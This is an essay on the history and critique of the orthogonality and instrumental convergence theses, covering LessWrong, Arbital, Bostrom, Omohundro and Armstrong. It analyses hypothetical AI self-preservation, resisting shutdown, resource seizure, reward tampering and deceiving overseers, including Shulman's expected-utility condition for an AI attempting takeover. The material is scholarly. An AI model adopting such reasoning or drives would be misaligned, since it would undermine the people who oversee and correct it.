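# LessWrong and the critics of the case for AI existential risk: the writings on orthogonality and instrumental convergence

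## The two claims and the argument built on them

The orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis are claims about the goals of intelligent agents. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent can be extremely intelligent and still want almost anything, including things that people would find pointless. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents that want very different things would still share some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Much of the argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity or take control of its future depends on these two theses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, gave both their standard wording in 2012. Writers in and around the internet forum LessWrong did much to shape them, and much of the most detailed criticism appeared there too.

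### The forums and Arbital

LessWrong is a discussion forum about how to reason well. The moderators' *New User's Guide to LessWrong* calls one way of reasoning more rational than another if it leads more often to true beliefs and good decisions. The forum grew out of the Sequences, a long series of blog posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory and dangers of advanced AI, founded the site in 2009 partly in the hope that better reasoning would help people think about AI. According to a history of the site on the EA Forum, activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015 and recovered after a relaunch in late 2017. AI has since become the main subject of its posts. One reader, commenting on the guide, worried that new users would notice the gap between those posts and the guide's description of LessWrong as a site about rationality.

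The moderators hold new users who write about AI to a stricter standard than others. They ask these users to take account of the arguments already on the site, and may reject a first post that does not. This probably explains why critics there tend to answer particular earlier posts in the forum's own vocabulary, which makes their objections precise but hard for an outsider to follow.

The LessWrong team also runs the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 for researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It began with between 50 and 100 members. According to a reply under *What's changing with the new Forum*, the two sites share a database, so everything on the Alignment Forum, including comments, also appears on LessWrong. The Effective Altruism Forum, or EA Forum, is a separate site that dates from 2014. It has the support of the Centre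 for Effective Altruism and serves a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. It keeps its own comments, so an essay posted both there and on LessWrong has two discussions.

Arbital was a wiki whose makers hoped it would succeed Wikipedia. Between about 2015 and 2017, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote explanations of alignment ideas for it, but few people read them at the time, according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*. In December 2016 alexei and Eric B, in *Arbital as single conversational locus*, proposed that it replace the declining LessWrong as the community's meeting place. The project ended in 2017. In February 2025 the LessWrong team moved Arbital's public pages into LessWrong's own wiki, and *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* puts Yudkowsky's share at about a quarter of a million words. The pages on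 the two theses are therefore mostly the work of people who accept those theses, and they are older than the dates on the current site suggest.

Votes on these sites are a poor measure of agreement. An upvote on LessWrong means that the voter wants to see more writing of that kind, and users with a high standing have stronger votes. Since 2022 readers have also been able to vote on whether they agree, but only with comments. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), which looks back on the first year of the book of that name, had 526 points and 51 comments. The points are a sum of weighted votes and don't show how many readers accept the book's argument. A long comment section is no sign of quality either. The outgoing head of the EA Forum's team reports in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that drama drew the most engagement and led to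 the worst comments. But the comments do preserve objections, the author's answers and now and then a concession, sometimes years after the original post.

### Goals, utility and the paperclip maximizer

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of airplane passengers, most of whom bought tickets to get somewhere, not because they have a special drive to buy tickets. In the same way, an AI could gather resources without any built-in desire for them. For a related reason, Stuart Armstrong writes of an AI's final goals rather than its ethics in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, to avoid assuming it has human motives.

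A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Since an agent rarely knows for certain what its actions will lead to, it has to weigh each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is its utility. An expected utility maximizer picks the action for which this sum is highest.

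The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only final goal is more paperclips. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky makes its utility proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by how long each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Suppose one plan yields 1,000 paperclips for certain, another offers an even chance of 3,000 or none, and all the paperclips would last equally long. The expected numbers are 1,000 and 1,500, so the machine takes the gamble. It only has to prefer, of any two plans it has evaluated, the one from which it expects more paperclips, and need not be able to find the best possible plan.

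The example illustrates both theses. The machine is clever and its goal is absurd. Even without ill will toward anyone, it would seek matter and energy to make paperclips, and it would resist any change to its goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips.

Readers have interpreted the paperclip maximizer in two ways. Many took it as a story about a careless instruction, in which people ask for paperclips and get far too many. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a case where people try to give the AI some other goal, but its internal workings settle on one that looks arbitrary to a human. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* records the dispute, and its new title is meant to favor Yudkowsky's reading. The difference matters for the argument below because better instructions would help with a careless request but might do nothing about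 a goal that arises inside the AI.

### Bostrom's wording

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis by describing intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that almost any level of intelligence could "in principle" go together with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He sets aside whether a paperclip maximizer would count as wise or fully rational in some richer sense, because a machine could fail that test and still be very powerful.

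The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible in principle. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) any particular goal would be easy in practice. It also does not imply that anyone will want to build a paperclip maximizer. The version of Arbital's orthogonality page on the AI Alignment Forum states explicitly that the space of possible designs contains both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice. The thesis leaves open how likely a laboratory is to produce either kind. Bostrom does say that an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare, but this is a separate claim about engineering, which someone could reject while accepting the thesis.

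Some writers defend a stronger version of orthogonality. Weak orthogonality is the claim that intelligent agents with odd goals can exist. Strong orthogonality, in the formulation now hosted on LessWrong, adds that pursuing an odd goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. Even the strong version is only a claim about how hard such agents are to build, not a forecast of which ones people will build.

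Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that several instrumental values are "convergent", meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His candidates are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

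Bostrom claims that instrumental convergence holds in a wide range of cases, not in all of them, and he gives exceptions to his own examples. An agent might change its final goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. It might forgo knowledge that isn't worth the effort of acquiring, or its competitors might already hold everything worth acquiring. Arbital likewise treats instrumental convergence as a default. An agent with a small, bounded task and a built-in aversion to side effects would have little use for extra resources, though someone would have to make the effort to design it that way. The page adds that such claims "are not futurological predictions", since they concern the space of possible agents and leave open what developers will try to build and whether they will succeed.

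The phrase "useful for almost any goal" can also mislead. A traveler could reach San Francisco on a $20,000 ticket, which beats staying at home, but a $400 ticket gets there too. A convergent strategy has to be better than the alternatives for most goals, not just better than doing nothing. "Acquire resources" passes this test fairly easily because it is so general. "Take resources from humans by force" is much more specific, and it has to be better than trading, waiting and cooperating.

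### The argument in five steps

The argument that the two theses serve runs as follows.

1. People build a very capable AI, one that surpasses them at the kinds of work by which they control the world.
2. The AI is goal-directed, in the sense that it reliably acts to bring about certain outcomes.
3. Its final goals differ from ours.
4. Those goals give it reasons to gain power.
5. It succeeds, and humanity loses control of its future or dies out.

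Power here has its everyday sense of control over resources, people and one's own continued operation. Later writers gave it a mathematical definition.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence alone does not guarantee that a machine will come to care about what good and thoughtful people care about. This supports the claim that the AI's goals differ from ours by removing an objection to it, but it falls far short of showing that the goals will differ. That depends on how developers make the machine and how well they control the result.

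Instrumental convergence supports the next step, from having goals to having reasons to gain power. This step also depends on further assumptions. The AI must already be goal-directed, and it must understand its situation well enough to see, for instance, that it would achieve more with more computers. (Arbital's page, written when AI was much weaker, put the machine learning of 2016 below that level.) Its goals must also make more power worth having.

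The most dramatic versions also assume that the AI has no serious rivals. Bostrom's case for unlimited expansion concerns such a superintelligence, which he calls a singleton. Arbital's paperclip maximizer, which turns all reachable matter into 10<sup>55</sup> paperclips, is "initially unopposed". Bostrom concedes that for an agent with rivals, the reasons to expand are complicated in ways nobody yet fully understands. An AI that could easily win has a much stronger reason to try than one that would probably lose, so the case for the fourth step depends partly on the fifth.

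Both theses can be true without a catastrophe following. Engineers might build only systems that answer questions and never act to bring anything about. They might build agents but succeed in giving them goals that people would endorse, or tasks too limited to make power worth seeking. An AI with alien goals might want power but keep working for its owners because it judges that rivals and safeguards would defeat it. Bostrom worries that such an AI would stop behaving well as soon as its situation changed in its favor. This is a serious worry, but it comes true only if the situation does change.

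Arbital points out that a claim about all possible minds is false if even one mind is an exception, while a claim that some possible mind has a property needs only one example to be true. Orthogonality is plausible largely because it is the second kind of claim, but for the same reason it tells us little about the particular machine that somebody will build. Bostrom concludes only that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values we associate with wisdom, or that one with a harmless-sounding goal will leave human interests alone. These conclusions remove reasons for feeling safe, but a prediction of disaster also requires a defense of the remaining steps, and moderate doubts about each of them add up. A person who gives every step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33 percent.

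Katja Grace, Joseph Carlsmith and others later divided the argument differently. Some of these writers say they argue from "first principles", a phrase that the AI researcher Richard Ngo made familiar in this debate with *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability.) Ngo means that he takes no earlier claims for granted and works the case out again from stated premises, not that he proves it from axioms. His premises are that we will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with ours, and that they will gain control of humanity's future. He argues that there is a significant chance of all this "without a concerted effort to prevent it".

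Ngo argues separately for these premises, which do not follow from Bostrom's claims. He expects AIs to be goal-directed because many training environments reward it, and he expects their goals to be wrong because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. These are claims about how people train machines, and evidence can count against them. Ngo accepts that many of his arguments would no longer apply if the field moved away from machine learning.

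## 2001 to 2012: how the two claims were first argued

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

For several years Yudkowsky believed roughly the opposite of the orthogonality thesis. He expected a superintelligence to find the right goals by itself, and he wanted to build one soon. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he described humanity's role in the cosmos as becoming or creating its successors.

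In a series of autobiographical essays in September 2008, Yudkowsky described how he had come to believe that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be far more moral. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and he reasoned that nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. When someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he took it for denial, he recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008).

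By 1997 he had an argument for building such a mind that seemed to work whether or not morality was real. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs it. Either life has meaning or it has none, and if it has none, every outcome has a utility of zero. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and *D* the difference that building a superintelligence would make to expected utility in that case. The total difference is then

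*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *D*,

which has the same sign as *D* however small *p* is. We can therefore reason as if life has meaning. People have failed for 2,500 years to work out what that meaning is, so we need a superintelligence to do it. Anyone who protests that the machine would wipe out humanity must think either that this would be right, or that nothing is right, and in the second case the protest has no force.

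The arithmetic is correct, but the list of cases is incomplete. Yudkowsky had assumed that if anything is right, it would compel any mind that understood it. This leaves out the possibility that nothing compels every mind and people still care whether they live. Fabulich (1999) came close to this objection on a mailing list at the time, pointing out in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that a goal can have value to one agent and to nobody else, so "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all" are not the only options. Yudkowsky (1999) answered the same day that his design no longer depended on objective morality. He said the AI only had to assume that one option in any choice was "most correct", even if it started with no goals. It is hard to see what "most correct" could mean for an agent with no goals unless the design still depends on objective morality.

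In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky describes the doubt that eventually mattered. In 2000, he recognized that some people would prefer that an AI not kill them even if life had no meaning. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was paying for his work at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and Yudkowsky felt he owed him an answer. He began to design a fallback morality for an AI to use if it found no other. He thought of this as a small repair, but he now had to describe a morality in terms a programmer could use, rather than appeal to a mysterious essence of rightness.

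The first result was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long design document in which Yudkowsky set out the features that would make an AI benevolent. He still treated these features as a precaution. In a 2002 mailing-list answer about the design, he added in passing that it could also handle an objective morality, if there was one.

Yudkowsky (2008) explains in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that a science fiction story finally changed his mind. He had been thinking of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. For the story, he invented a device that neither thinks nor evolves but still forces events toward a particular outcome. Comparing the three, he saw that each was what he called an optimization process, something that steers the future into a narrow region of what is possible. An intelligent machine would do this with a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility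 function over those outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machine would steer toward different outcomes. He realized that his own 1997 design would have turned everything in reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use", and would have pursued instrumental goals forever without a final goal for them to serve.

Yudkowsky was recalling this at least five years later, and he warns that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts the whole change between about 2000 and 2003. He changed his mind because he had come to picture an agent as a set of parts, one of which holds the goal and can be swapped for another. The orthogonality thesis is close to obvious for a machine with that structure. It may also be true of a machine whose goals and understanding develop together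 and can't be separated, but this picture doesn't show that.

### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky had already put the general argument into two essays published on consecutive days in June 2008. The first, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, treats "What will AIs be like?" as a trick question. All humans share one brain architecture, so they occupy a tiny dot in the space of possible minds, while "AI" covers nearly everything outside it. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which at least share the enzyme ATP synthase.

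He then calculates that a trillion bits are enough to specify 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> different minds. A claim that all of them do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has that many chances to be true. He therefore advises against saying either that all minds do something or that none do. The point that one example is enough to establish orthogonality, later repeated on Arbital, comes from this argument.

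One reader objected to the petunia comparison, arguing that a shared component is a poor measure of similarity. Every document in English contains the word "the", but *Hamlet* is still more like a Russian novel than like an English restaurant menu. Two AIs that solve the same problems might likewise resemble each other in the ways that matter. A more important objection came four years later, when MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay for discussion and a commenter asked about a much smaller set, the AIs that people could actually invent in the near future. Engineers will choose among designs they can think of, rather than pick a mind at random from the trillion-bit space, and they will keep adjusting one until it seems to do what they want.

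The second essay, *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (Yudkowsky, 2008), applies the count to persuasion. It claims that for any argument, some possible mind will not accept it. Yudkowsky reasons that a mind accepts an argument through some physical event in its machinery, such as a transistor putting out +3 volts. He says one could build an almost identical machine in which a little gray man climbs out from under the transistor at the right moment and sets its output to −3 volts, so that the machine does not accept the argument.

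He argues that an AI has no reasonable core behind its code, no ghost in the machine, that could read the code, find it mistaken and overrule it. Minds that reason soundly from the same evidence can also reach different conclusions. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A common rule adds one to each count and puts the chance of red on the next draw at (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7. A mind with different starting beliefs about the barrel could follow the laws of probability just as strictly and get 2/7.

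In the comments on *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, a reader who called himself a moral realist at heart (someone who thinks ethical questions have objective answers) suggested teaching an AI what humans believe about right and wrong and letting it figure out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would run to make that judgment, and where the code would come from. The reader answered that other code would write it, influenced by data from the world, and that if we could already say what the code was, the AI would not be smarter than us.

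Both have a point. People can build systems that reach conclusions nobody foresaw, but a procedure for judging moral claims has to come from somewhere. Their underlying disagreement is about whether a procedure that is good at finding the truth in general would also find moral truths and act on them. The example of the little gray man doesn't settle this, because one could just as easily imagine him interfering with a mind's arithmetic. A mind that gets its arithmetic wrong would build bad bridges, but Yudkowsky assumed that a mind that gets its ethics wrong would be no worse at anything else. The orthogonality thesis is true only if that assumption is correct.

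### Why a near miss might be as bad as a miss

In *Value is Fragile*, from January 2009, Yudkowsky argues that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. He thinks a mind with strange goals is very unlikely to produce a future worth having, such as one with alien art and alien friendships.

His main example is boredom. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition. It would find the best experience available and replay it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that values the feeling of having made a discovery but doesn't care whether there was one. He argues that most possible agents would explore only while it was useful and then stick with the best option found. This is his answer to the objection that any successful mind would need boredom because exploring is useful. Humans want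 some novelty for its own sake, which he regards as a quirk of our evolution.

If he is right, the third step of the argument for catastrophe becomes easier to defend, because an AI could cause catastrophe even if its goals were close to ours and left out only one important thing. But his examples all assume a mind powerful enough to remake the world to fit a single goal. Several commenters thought the conclusion was much weaker when many agents with different goals compete.

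*On the fragility of values*, a later LessWrong post, argues that values are fragile while they are being defined but fairly robust once someone has written them out in full. Let *U* be a complete and correct statement of human values, and suppose the AI maximizes *U* + *W*, where *W* is an irrelevant extra that can vary by at most one unit. The world it chooses can then fall short of the best possible *U* by at most one unit, because a bigger loss would outweigh anything it could gain on *W*. That loss is negligible if *U* runs into the millions. This shows that an addition can be harmless, but Yudkowsky was worried about omissions. One commenter replied to that worry that a thing can be abundant without being anyone's goal, since people today produce plenty of carbon dioxide without trying to maximize it. That is true of by-products, but it gives us no particular reason to expect friendship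 or novelty to be among them.

### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro approached the question from economics. In a 2007 paper, he attributes four drives to self-improving AIs, which the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists as self-preservation, efficiency, acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he extends the claim to sufficiently advanced AI of any design. He defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for designers to prevent it.

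Omohundro (2009) gives the clearest short version of the argument in *AGI-08 Talk*, from March 2008. He asks the audience to think of a robot that only wants to play chess, and says it will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless someone designs it very carefully.

Omohundro starts with self-improvement. A better algorithm helps the robot in every later game. Suppose it has time for a million games and wins half of them. If it gives up a thousand games to study its own code and then wins 60 percent of the rest, it ends with 599,400 wins instead of 500,000. A mistake that changed its goals would be just as lasting, so it will first try to understand itself and state its goals clearly. He doubts that anyone could stop this. The robot would treat a lock on its code as one more problem to solve, and if its designers made it hate altering itself, it might build another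 program to do the work. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how fast such improvement would go.

Omohundro turns next to rationality. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and end up where they began. At $200 a trip, they lose $600 each round. This is called a money pump. Omohundro cites a theorem from economics that an agent is open to losses of this kind unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. Competition and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that are being exploited now. He argues that a self-improving AI would look for all its possible weaknesses in advance and remove those that didn't take too many resources to fix. Whether rationality requires a utility function became the subject of a long dispute of its own after 2017.

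The robot will also protect its utility function. If it came to care about checkers, it would play less chess, which is a loss by its present standards. Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the function stored in the machine has the value zero. It might take up so much memory that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. In the third case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict gives itself a real desire for revenge and shows this to its opponent. Its threat to retaliate is then believable, and the agent may never have to carry it out.

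A related worry is that the robot would cheat. It keeps a count in memory of the games it has won, and if its goal is to make that number large, it can raise the number without playing. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centers and ignored food. Omohundro thinks the problem disappears if the goal concerns games in the world and not the number in memory, but he doesn't explain how to write such a goal.

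The last two drives, self-protection and resource acquisition, follow easily from this. A robot can't play chess once someone has switched it off, so it will try to prevent this. More space, time, energy and matter would let it play more or better chess, so it will try to acquire them, no matter who has them now.

Much of this argument depends on how Omohundro defines intelligence near the start of the talk. He counts a system as intelligent if it pursues a goal by taking whatever actions in the world are most likely to achieve it, whether it uses neural networks, theorem provers or something else. An ordinary chess program, however strong, does not meet this definition. It searches only through positions on a board, and being switched off is not one of them, so it could become unbeatable without ever resisting being switched off. The drives apply to a robot that plans over the whole world,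 and he doesn't show that better chess playing leads to that kind of planning.

Even some agents that do plan over the world are exceptions. The LessWrong Wiki mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker might destroy itself so that only the stronger remains.

### When the drives would lead to catastrophe

Such drives need not lead to disaster, just as most people want more money but few rob banks. In a 2010 manuscript, *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks*, Shulman examined when they would.

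The choice facing the AI comes down to a comparison. Let *p* be its chance of succeeding if it tries to seize control, *S* the utility of success, *F* the utility of failure and *C* the utility of continuing to cooperate. It has reason to try only if

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *C*.

Suppose success is worth 100 and failure 0. An AI that could get 40 by cooperating should try only if its chance of success is above 40 percent, and one that could get 95 should try only if its chance is above 95 percent. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much more the AI wants than it can get peacefully. An AI that could almost achieve its goal with a modest budget has little reason to gamble, while a paperclip maximizer, which would place little value on anything short of the whole universe, would accept terrible odds. People could make an attempt less attractive by reducing its chance of success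 or making cooperation more rewarding.

### Bostrom's arguments

Bostrom brought the two lines of thought together in 2012. He credits Omohundro with the idea behind instrumental convergence but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it.

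Bostrom begins his argument for orthogonality with the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would presumably learn what is good, and that this knowledge might move it to act well. The objection fails if the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate anyone and that action also needs a desire. Many philosophers think Hume was wrong, so Bostrom gives three ways in which orthogonality could be true even if they are right.

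- Beliefs about the good may motivate, but an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them.
- Some beliefs may be motivating on their own, but an agent could be as intelligent as you like without ever acquiring them.
- A system could be very intelligent and so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, in which case claims about how beliefs motivate would not apply to it.

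Bostrom handles objective morality in a similar way. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is, because his definition of intelligence covers only skills like prediction and planning, and the man could be excellent at both. So could a machine that lacked whatever faculty it takes to see moral facts and obey them.

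This defense is strong, but it relies on a narrow definition of intelligence. It shows that a powerful planner without moral insight is conceivable, not that the methods that produce powerful planners will leave moral insight out. Bostrom also lists some small exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

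Bostrom's arguments for the five convergent goals broadly follow Omohundro's but add many qualifications. An agent whose goal extends into the future has reason to preserve itself, because it can usually do more for the goal if it still exists. Keeping its goals intact is in one way more basic than self-preservation. Software can copy itself and change bodies, so it may have little reason to protect a particular machine, provided that something with the same goals carries on.

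Greater intelligence improves an agent's decisions, but only some gains in intelligence are worth the resources they take. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and digests part of its own brain. Bostrom also disagrees quietly with Omohundro about rationality. Inconsistent beliefs can make an agent lose money to a clever bookmaker, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmakers, or simply refuses to bet, has no strong reason to remove every inconsistency.

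Better technology is useful to almost anyone who wants to shape the world, though what counts as better depends on that person's goals. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have been right about their own interests.

His longest argument concerns resources, where he tries to show that even modest goals could lead to unlimited expansion. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then use more resources to check that there really are 32, and check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but as long as checking costs the agent nothing it cares about and no other action has higher expected utility, it never has a reason to stop. Nor does it help if the AI cares less about the distant future. Suppose it discounts everything *t* years away by a factor *d*<sup>*t*</sup>, and that launching a probe costs *c* and brings in resources worth *r* at about the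 same time. The value today of a launch in year *t* is

*d*<sup>*t*</sup> × (*r* − *c*),

which shrinks as *t* grows but never changes sign. If one probe is worth launching now, another will be worth launching in a hundred million years.

The reasoning is sound for the agent Bostrom describes, but it depends heavily on the condition about costs. With a small penalty for energy use, the agent would stop checking once the gain in certainty fell below the penalty. An AI on Earth would also have to take its extra resources from somebody, at some risk to the 32 paperclips it already has. The unrivaled superintelligence that Bostrom mainly has in mind would not face that risk.

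Bostrom also describes four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. Two match Omohundro's exceptions: making a commitment that others will believe, and saving the resources needed to store a goal it will hardly ever use. In the other two, somebody else has preferences about the agent's goals, or the agent itself does, such as a wish to become compassionate. Bostrom points out that people do something like this when they decide to have a child, knowing they will come to love someone they don't yet care about. Other people's preferences could matter in practice, because an AI's developers will certainly have preferences about its goals and may be able to reward or punish it accordingly.

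Bostrom's footnote that possible does not mean easy applies to harmful and harmless goals alike, since he refers to "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal". It is therefore also doubtful that a programmer could type in "make paperclips" and get a pure paperclip maximizer.

### Could AI be a tool?

All these arguments concern agents. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked on LessWrong why an advanced AI had to be an agent. He raised the question in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a long post explaining why he would not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's organization.

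Karnofsky distinguished between two kinds of AI, agents and tools, which both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool reports it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, and a person decides what to do. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than any person but leaves the driving to the user. If a tool's plan for ending a disease involved killing the patients, the person would see this and reject it, so the designers would not need a perfect statement of human values before switching the tool on. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected this possibility, and that its work on giving agents safe goals might therefore be irrelevant.

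Yudkowsky replied in June 2012, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that people can judge a driving route because they know what a bad one looks like, but a superintelligence's plan might have more consequences than anyone could read about in a lifetime. The tool would therefore have to choose which to mention. To choose well, it would need to know which consequences people care about, and this is a large part of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid. Yudkowsky thought of such a system as one design among several and did not call it impossible, but he thought it would need much of the same theory and the same specialists to make it safe.

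The reply works best against the most powerful tools. Instrumental convergence applies to plans as well as agents. If gathering resources and disabling opponents help with most goals, the best plans for most goals will include them, whoever carries the plans out. A user who follows a plan without understanding it loses much of the protection Karnofsky was counting on. But the reply doesn't apply to tools whose output people can check, such as a proof or a bridge design, and there may be many useful tools of that kind. A tool that only answers questions also has no evident reason to resist being replaced, so Karnofsky had identified a real difference between being intelligent and having the drives.

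The essayist Gwern Branwen gave a different answer in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern accepts that tools might be safer but argues that people will not stick to them. One reason is economic. A tool has to wait for a human to read and approve its advice, and in work such as high-speed trading the opportunity has gone by then, so a firm that lets its AI act will beat one that doesn't. The other reason is that an agent should learn faster than a system that only takes in what people give it, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time. These abilities would also make it a better adviser.

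This claim about incentives supports the second step of the argument for catastrophe better than anything in Omohundro or Bostrom, who assume that the AI is an agent. Gwern's agents, however, are only systems that choose and carry out actions. A program that trades shares all day without supervision is an agent in this sense, but it may have no goal that extends beyond the market or past the close of trading.

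## 2013 to 2017: the claims defended and made more exact

### Armstrong's three steps

Bostrom had shown that a brilliant planner with an absurd goal is conceivable, but people might still be unable to make one. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to show that they could. He posted a draft, *General purpose intelligence*, on LessWrong in 2012 and published a revised version in 2013.

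Armstrong concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he makes exceptions for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to be workable. He argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal. He defines intelligence as efficiency at achieving goals, and he counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points.

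Armstrong begins with agents that could exist in theory, such as AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent that no real computer could run. In the draft, he wrote that AIXI would work with any utility function. A commenter pointed out that AIXI maximizes only a reward that arrives through its senses, and that nobody knows an easy way to give it goals about the outside world. The published version claims only that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal. This leaves a gap, because an agent that maximizes its count of paperclips might accept a wrong count instead of making more paperclips.

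Armstrong then imagines asking such an ideal agent to design a smaller one that could run in our universe and would pursue the same goal, *G*. If the ideal agent could succeed, an efficient real agent with goal *G* is possible. Someone who denies the thesis has to say that for some *G* the ideal agent would fail. They also have to say that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail at the same task, that neither training nor evolution could produce such an agent, and that a rich society determined to achieve *G* could not achieve it.

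One reader of the draft felt that the extra conditions on the list did not strengthen the argument. Anyone who thinks that no efficient agent can have goal *G* will expect every attempt to make one to fail, and Armstrong says that the later conditions follow from the first. The condition about a determined society is the most persuasive, since people have pursued very odd projects with great skill. But they usually did so for money, glory or God, so their success shows only that a competent agent can have an odd instrumental goal, not that it could have the same goal as a final one.

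The second step assumes that people can build an AI about as capable as an average person. The thesis is trivially true of a design with a replaceable utility function, like the one Yudkowsky had pictured. Neural networks, evolved programs and human beings don't work like this, so Armstrong looks for arguments that cover them too. A digital copy of a human brain would want whatever the original wanted, and humans have had goals as different as sainthood and eating parts of themselves. For goals that no human has had, he proposes building an AI with two parts that act as gunman and victim, since a person with a gun to their head will do almost anything. One part measures progress toward *G* and punishes the other, which is as clever as a human and wants above all to survive.

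This machine would act as though it wanted *G*, but only while the threat worked. The clever part would have a strong reason to disable or deceive the part making the threat. Armstrong expects that a humanlike victim would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages side with their captors, but this is a guess about human psychology.

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable in the third step, which concerns superhuman AI, because the process that produces such a machine might lead only to certain goals. He calls one possibility Incompleteness, meaning that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence we design could have. The more extreme possibility, Convergence, is that every superintelligence we design would end up with one of a small set of goals.

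Convergence would have to happen even if people tried to prevent it. A designer with an immoral goal who suspected that clever machines become moral would do everything possible to stop this, and would have to fail. Armstrong admits that this argument is weaker against Incompleteness, which is all a critic needs to refute the orthogonality thesis.

His best argument uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that answers questions accurately. Suppose someone connects one to a human-level AI with goal *G*. The human-level AI asks the oracle what would follow from each action it is considering and takes the one that best serves *G*, so together they act as a superintelligence with that goal. A critic must say either that oracles are impossible or that they would stop predicting accurately when used for the wrong purpose. The pair could choose only among actions that one of them had thought of, but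 would still choose far better than any human.

Armstrong also imagines a committee of human-level AIs that checks everything a superintelligence does and keeps it working toward *G*. He accepts that this arrangement fails if the superintelligence can always trick the committee. People who think nobody could oversee a superintelligence therefore can't use this argument for orthogonality, though many of them rely on the thesis.

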